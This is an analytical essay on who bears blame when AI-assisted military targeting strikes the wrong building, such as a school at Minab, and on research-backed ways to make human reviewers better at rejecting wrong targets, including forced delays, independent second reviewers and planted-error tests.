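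After the strike on the tax office, the analyst would be the easiest person to blame. She is probably the most junior of the three, and her mistake would be easy to describe: she confirmed the score without opening a current image. The legal adviser could show that her advice was correct on the facts in the folder. The commander could show that he had followed the procedure and relied on trained staff, although he would still be responsible for the strike in the broad sense officials usually mean.

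Whether the analyst deserves blame depends on how she had to work. If she had an hour and a current image on her screen, she neglected her job. If her superiors gave her 20 seconds and told her to check only whether the target was a man, they are more to blame than she is. The legal adviser would also be at fault if she knew analysts worked this way and never told the commander.

Past cases only partly support Elish's prediction. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees. Those punished for the Kunduz strike included a general, and nobody was punished for the Kabul strike.

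A dereliction charge over Minab could create a crumple zone. Just Security suggests that liability would follow if investigators could tie the failure to update the data to a specific person. But that person might have been responsible for thousands of records, and more senior people decided not to wait for the updates. Rona thinks policymakers may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the attack, since a commander who should have known that his policies would lead to unlawful deaths could face charges. He says Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" might be used against Hegseth, but only if someone could show that the remarks led to changes in the rules and that those changes led to the strike.

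### Whether anyone can trace the error

Investigators can't blame the right person until they know whether the software was involved. After the 2024 strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had helped to identify the target. The military may have had records that it didn't search or didn't want to disclose. If it had none, nobody could find out whether a score was wrong or whether staff were reasonable to rely on it.

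Armed forces can record the data behind a strike decision, as the US Navy did on the Vincennes. The output of modern software is harder to reconstruct because the software can change after a strike. If a supplier has since updated the model, investigators who enter the same reports may get a score of 71 instead of 92. They would need the version in use that day, its settings, the date of each source and a record of what the reviewer saw on her screen.

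Bo warns that these systems are hard to explain and audit, which could seriously hamper investigations, and she recommends better logs of decisions. She also argues that planners who fed outdated data into a system that could have flagged its age would violate the duty to take precautions by setting it up that way. Investigators would then have to question the people who configured the software as well as those who used it.

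Investigators who rely on logs could still blame the wrong person. Software can record every click the analyst makes, but it won't record a meeting at which commanders decide to skip vetting, so the log would reveal far more about the analyst's conduct than about the commanders'.

The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report suggests that the Pentagon is also unclear about who oversees its AI. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The department's six principles for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring, come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said a memo is "not a department instruction".

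The office that promotes those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter defining its members' duties.

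These findings concern ten projects and the offices around them, so they don't show that investigators failed to trace any particular strike. But where nobody monitors a system in use, a commander can truthfully say he was never told how often it was wrong, which makes recklessness harder to prove. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to write the charter and address the staff shortage. Pentagon officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

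## What makes reviewers better at refusing wrong targets

A remedy is worthwhile if it increases refusals of wrong targets by much more than it increases refusals of correct ones. Researchers who study AI advice use a similar standard called appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of it as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination".

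According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for overreliance either make people consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on medical staff, students and online volunteers, not on people who review targets.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If a reviewer has to write down what she thinks a building is before she learns what the software recommends, she can't simply adopt its answer. Any disagreement is also obvious to her and to anyone who reads the record later.

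In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first may therefore lead reviewers to refuse more wrong targets, but also more valid ones.

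Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer is not enough on its own. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers when the machine gave a different one.

In targeting, it is hard to have reviewers judge a building without knowing that someone or something has picked it out, because they can infer this from seeing it in the queue. Staff could hide this by mixing each nominated building with four others from the same town and asking the reviewer what each one is for. The reviewer would then have five times as many buildings to look at, which might be acceptable for planned strikes but not for most dynamic ones.

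A reviewer also needs to be able to answer "I can't tell", and that answer should stop the strike until someone finds more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less, answer more accurately and suspend judgement somewhat more often, but it did not significantly weaken the AI's effect. A "don't know" button would probably achieve little by itself, so an army could also require the reviewer to name the evidence that justifies an approval, so that approving is no longer the easiest choice.

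### Forced delays

Software can prevent a reviewer from approving a target until a minimum time has passed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a delay and two related designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before they saw it, and others saw it only if they asked.

These designs, as a group, led people to accept wrong advice less often than designs that displayed the suggestion with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. The main comparison pooled the designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that reviewers who can choose their own tools may choose less effective ones.

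A two-minute delay on each of 1,000 targets would add about 33 hours of staff time. That is a small burden for planned strikes, but the delay may be too long for dynamic ones, and an analyst could spend the two minutes answering messages instead of reviewing the target. Locking the approval button until she has opened a current image might work better than locking it for a fixed time.

### Confidence scores and explanations

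Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which nominations to examine most closely. If 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 nominations with the lowest scores, a reviewer who examines only those 200 will see 80% of the errors. But if the errors come from an outdated database that the software treats as fact, they may be spread evenly across the scores, and the 200 lowest-scoring nominations will then contain only ten of them.

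Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the AI's reliability. That adjustment alone did not improve their decisions, partly because someone who rightly doubts a recommendation may not have a better answer.

Recent evidence on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors is discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the detail and explanations shown with an AI's advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. Changing the display affected how often people followed correct advice but did not detectably change how often they rejected wrong advice. In targeting, a display with the same effect would change how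 often reviewers refused correct targets, but they would refuse wrong ones about as often as before.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a bare label, with written reasons or with highlighted text. With a bare label, tutors erred on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and online participants on 75.5%. With written reasons alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. This gives little hope that an explanation will help experts resist a bad recommendation, though it doesn't prove that the reasons cancelled the tutors' advantage.

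Explanations also take time to read, and War on the Rocks points out that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. For the supposed command post, a list of the intercepts behind the score would probably help more than a written argument that the building is a headquarters, because the reviewer could open and check the intercepts.

### Training on the system's failures

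Instructors can show reviewers a system's mistakes instead of only telling them that it makes some. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly. The group was small, and although checking more thoroughly can help people catch more errors, it doesn't guarantee that they will.

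In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) taught some participants in a simulated flying task about automation bias. The trained participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but were just as likely as the others to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. Similar training might help analysts reject a tax office labelled as a headquarters, but might not help them notice a school that the software had never flagged.

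The training also goes out of date when the model changes. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's Claude in Maven with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. An analyst who had learned where Claude tended to misread a report would have had to start again. An army that changes models should expect to repeat the training and any tests of its reviewers.

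### A second reviewer with separate sources

If two reviewers each miss half of all wrong targets and their misses are independent, a quarter of the wrong targets get through, because the second reviewer catches half of those the first misses. If both use the same data and it misleads them about the same targets, the second catches none of those the first misses, and half get through.

Real pairs will often fall in between. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from a database that both reviewers treat as correct, so neither can catch them. Each reviewer catches 50 of the other 60, and so alone misses half of the total. If their remaining misses are independent, about 42 errors get past both. The second reviewer has removed about eight errors instead of 25, and a third who relies on the same database would remove only one or two more.

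The shared source at Minab may have been a map. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that American intelligence maps did not show the building had become a school.

The flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues also compared pairs with people working alone. Pairs were just as likely to follow wrong instructions and to miss unreported problems. They worked side by side with the same instruments, so the result is weak evidence about a second analyst in another office who has her own satellite image and doesn't know what the first one decided. It is still a reason not to judge a review by how many people signed it.

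Using separate sources takes more work, since someone has to collect a new image or find an analyst who knows the town. Adding a second reviewer also blocks more lawful strikes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct targets, their mistakes are independent, and either can stop a strike, together they will block nearly 10% of correct targets.

### A dissenting team

Armies can assign a team to argue that a proposed target is wrong, as the inspector general suggested after the Kabul strike. When aerials on a building suggest that it is a command post, the team asks what else could explain them and what should be visible if the building were an office.

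If a review team objects to every target, its objections alone give the commander no information. The team's value depends on the evidence it finds, such as a tax authority's website that lists the target's address, and on whether the commander reads that evidence.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than one playing the part of a dissenter. The participants weren't choosing targets, but commanders could apply the lesson by asking the analyst who doubts an identification to make the case against it.

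A full team can't examine 1,000 targets in a day, so commanders would have to reserve it for doubtful or dangerous cases. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This would make it possible to handle the number of targets, but the essay gives no test results, and software that reads only the existing target folder would repeat the folder's errors.

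### Limits on targets per reviewer

Some medical work already has limits on how much one person may check. Under American federal rules, a laboratory worker who screens cell samples for cancer may examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Laboratories must also have a second person rescreen at least 10% of the slides passed as normal.

Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, asked five radiologists to read some scans at their usual speed and others twice as fast. At the faster speed, the average share of scans with a major missed finding rose from 10% to about 27%. This was a small pilot study, and searching a scan differs from judging what a building is for, but it is direct evidence that hurrying can make trained people less accurate.

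Faster planning makes a limit more important. Clubic reports Sankar's claim that preparing 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, staff time per strike would have fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. These figures cover planning, and other people may still review the targets. But if the number of reviewers stays the same, planners can now send targets much faster than reviewers can check them.

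A limit of 16 targets per eight-hour shift would give a reviewer half an hour for each. An army without enough reviewers would have to strike fewer targets that day. That is the limit's main drawback and also how it protects people, because the commander has to choose which targets can wait. The limit can't ensure that reviewers use the half hour to look for evidence against the target.

### Planting known errors

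An army could test which of these remedies works by running an exercise in which it knows some of the listed targets are wrong. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. An army would need stronger precautions to prevent a planted target from being mistaken for a real one, so the exercise should have no connection to live weapons.

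The testers begin with target nominations whose status they have established from good evidence. They plant several kinds of error, such as a tax office labelled as a command post, an entry ten years out of date or a clinic missing from the no-strike list. For each error, they record which sources would reveal it and whether the reviewer can access them. If she has no source that could reveal an error, her missing it is a fault in the process rather than in her judgement.

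If a reviewer rejects 12 of 40 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 30%, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from roughly 18% to 45%. If she rejected 120 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%. A small test can identify a very poor reviewer, but it can't rank two reviewers whose catch rates are fairly close.

The testers also have to count how many correct targets the reviewer rejects. If she rejects 30% of the wrong targets and also 108 of the 360 correct ones, which is 30%, her approval does not change the odds that a target is wrong. If she rejects only 18 of the correct ones, or 5%, her approval cuts those odds by about a quarter.

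To test a remedy, half the reviewers could use it while the others work as usual, with the same planted errors. One reviewer might catch 12 of 40 errors without the remedy and another might catch 20 with it, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 15 even if the remedy had no effect. Armies would therefore have to pool results from many reviewers and allow for some being better than others to begin with.

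Rare errors are also harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in artificial images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A test list in which one target in ten is a planted error may therefore overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in a war. If only one in 100 were planted, testers would need 4,000 nominations to include 40 errors. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, so an army might spread the test over many people and months of routine training.

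The same method can test a whole team. Testers would send the planted errors through the analyst, the legal adviser, the validation board and the commander, and count how many reach the final list. They could also check whether reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two analysts each miss 20 of 40 errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss about ten of the same errors. If they miss 18 of the same errors, the second analyst catches only two that the first missed.

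### Software that checks the target

Software can compare a target record with a current satellite image, a public map or a register of schools, and warn staff of any mismatch. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it can check every entry on a list of 1,000.

Palantir added tools of this general kind to Maven after the Minab strike, but public descriptions are vague. Zee News reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg the tools can "re-review underlying intelligence" for factors that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people missed. The person said the tools had already found some anomalies. Sankar rejects Bloomberg's account of the strike and thinks human error was the likely cause. He described the addition as AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own", in remarks quoted by Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*.

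Neither description makes clear whether the tools bring in new evidence. If they only reread the same intelligence, they could still be useful, for example by finding an analyst's note that contradicts the database, provided someone has linked the note to Maven. But if every document in the file repeats the same mistake, the documents will still look consistent on a second reading. Using a different language model for that reading may avoid the first model's errors, but it doesn't change what is in the file.

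The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine also blurs this distinction. Under the doctrine, AI is expected to compare data "from multiple platforms to corroborate veracity", according to Bloomberg. If two drones photograph the supposed command post, both photographs will show aerials on the roof. They are good evidence that the aerials exist but poor evidence of the building's use, because neither shows who works inside.

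Public sources are more independent of military databases, but they can be incomplete or falsified. A village clinic may not appear on any online map, and an enemy who learned how the software worked could register a barracks as a nursery. A match with a school register should therefore stop the strike while someone investigates, without automatically ruling out the target. Reviewers should give little weight to the lack of a match where the register is incomplete.

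What the screen shows staff also matters. They can judge the evidence themselves if they see the new wall and playground beside the old image, whereas a green tick alone is another output to trust. Bloomberg quotes the doctrine's warning that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications".

Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "some anomalies" how well the new tools work. Palantir or the Pentagon would have to report how many planted errors the tools flag, how many correct targets the tools flag by mistake, and whether staff using the tools catch more errors overall. The last result matters most, because staff may search less carefully once they have the tools.

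### When to require a human reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argued that people often can't do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms seem safe to use. He proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

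Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise what they call the "slap a human in it" approach. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together. Crootof and her colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole human-machine system, and they draw lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

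They don't go as far as Green, since they take no position on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision. But they ask regulators to specify the person's role. The roles they list include correcting errors, slowing a process down and answering for the result. Evidence that a commander performs one of these roles doesn't show that he performs another.

If these arguments were applied to targeting, an army could not cite human review as a safeguard against misidentification until it had measured how often reviewers catch wrong targets. Green's public review would be difficult, because an enemy could learn from the test results how to hide or disguise a headquarters. A congressional committee or an independent inspector could examine the results in secret, but the public would get much less assurance than Green has in mind.

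An army could also misuse the demand for evidence. If tests showed that reviewers caught only 30% of errors, officials who want faster strikes might call review useless and remove it. Yet if 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, those reviewers would prevent 15 wrongful strikes. An army that removed its reviewers would also need another way to meet its duty to verify targets. A poor result is a better reason to give reviewers new evidence and fewer targets, or to keep the software out of use until a further test shows that enough of its errors are caught.
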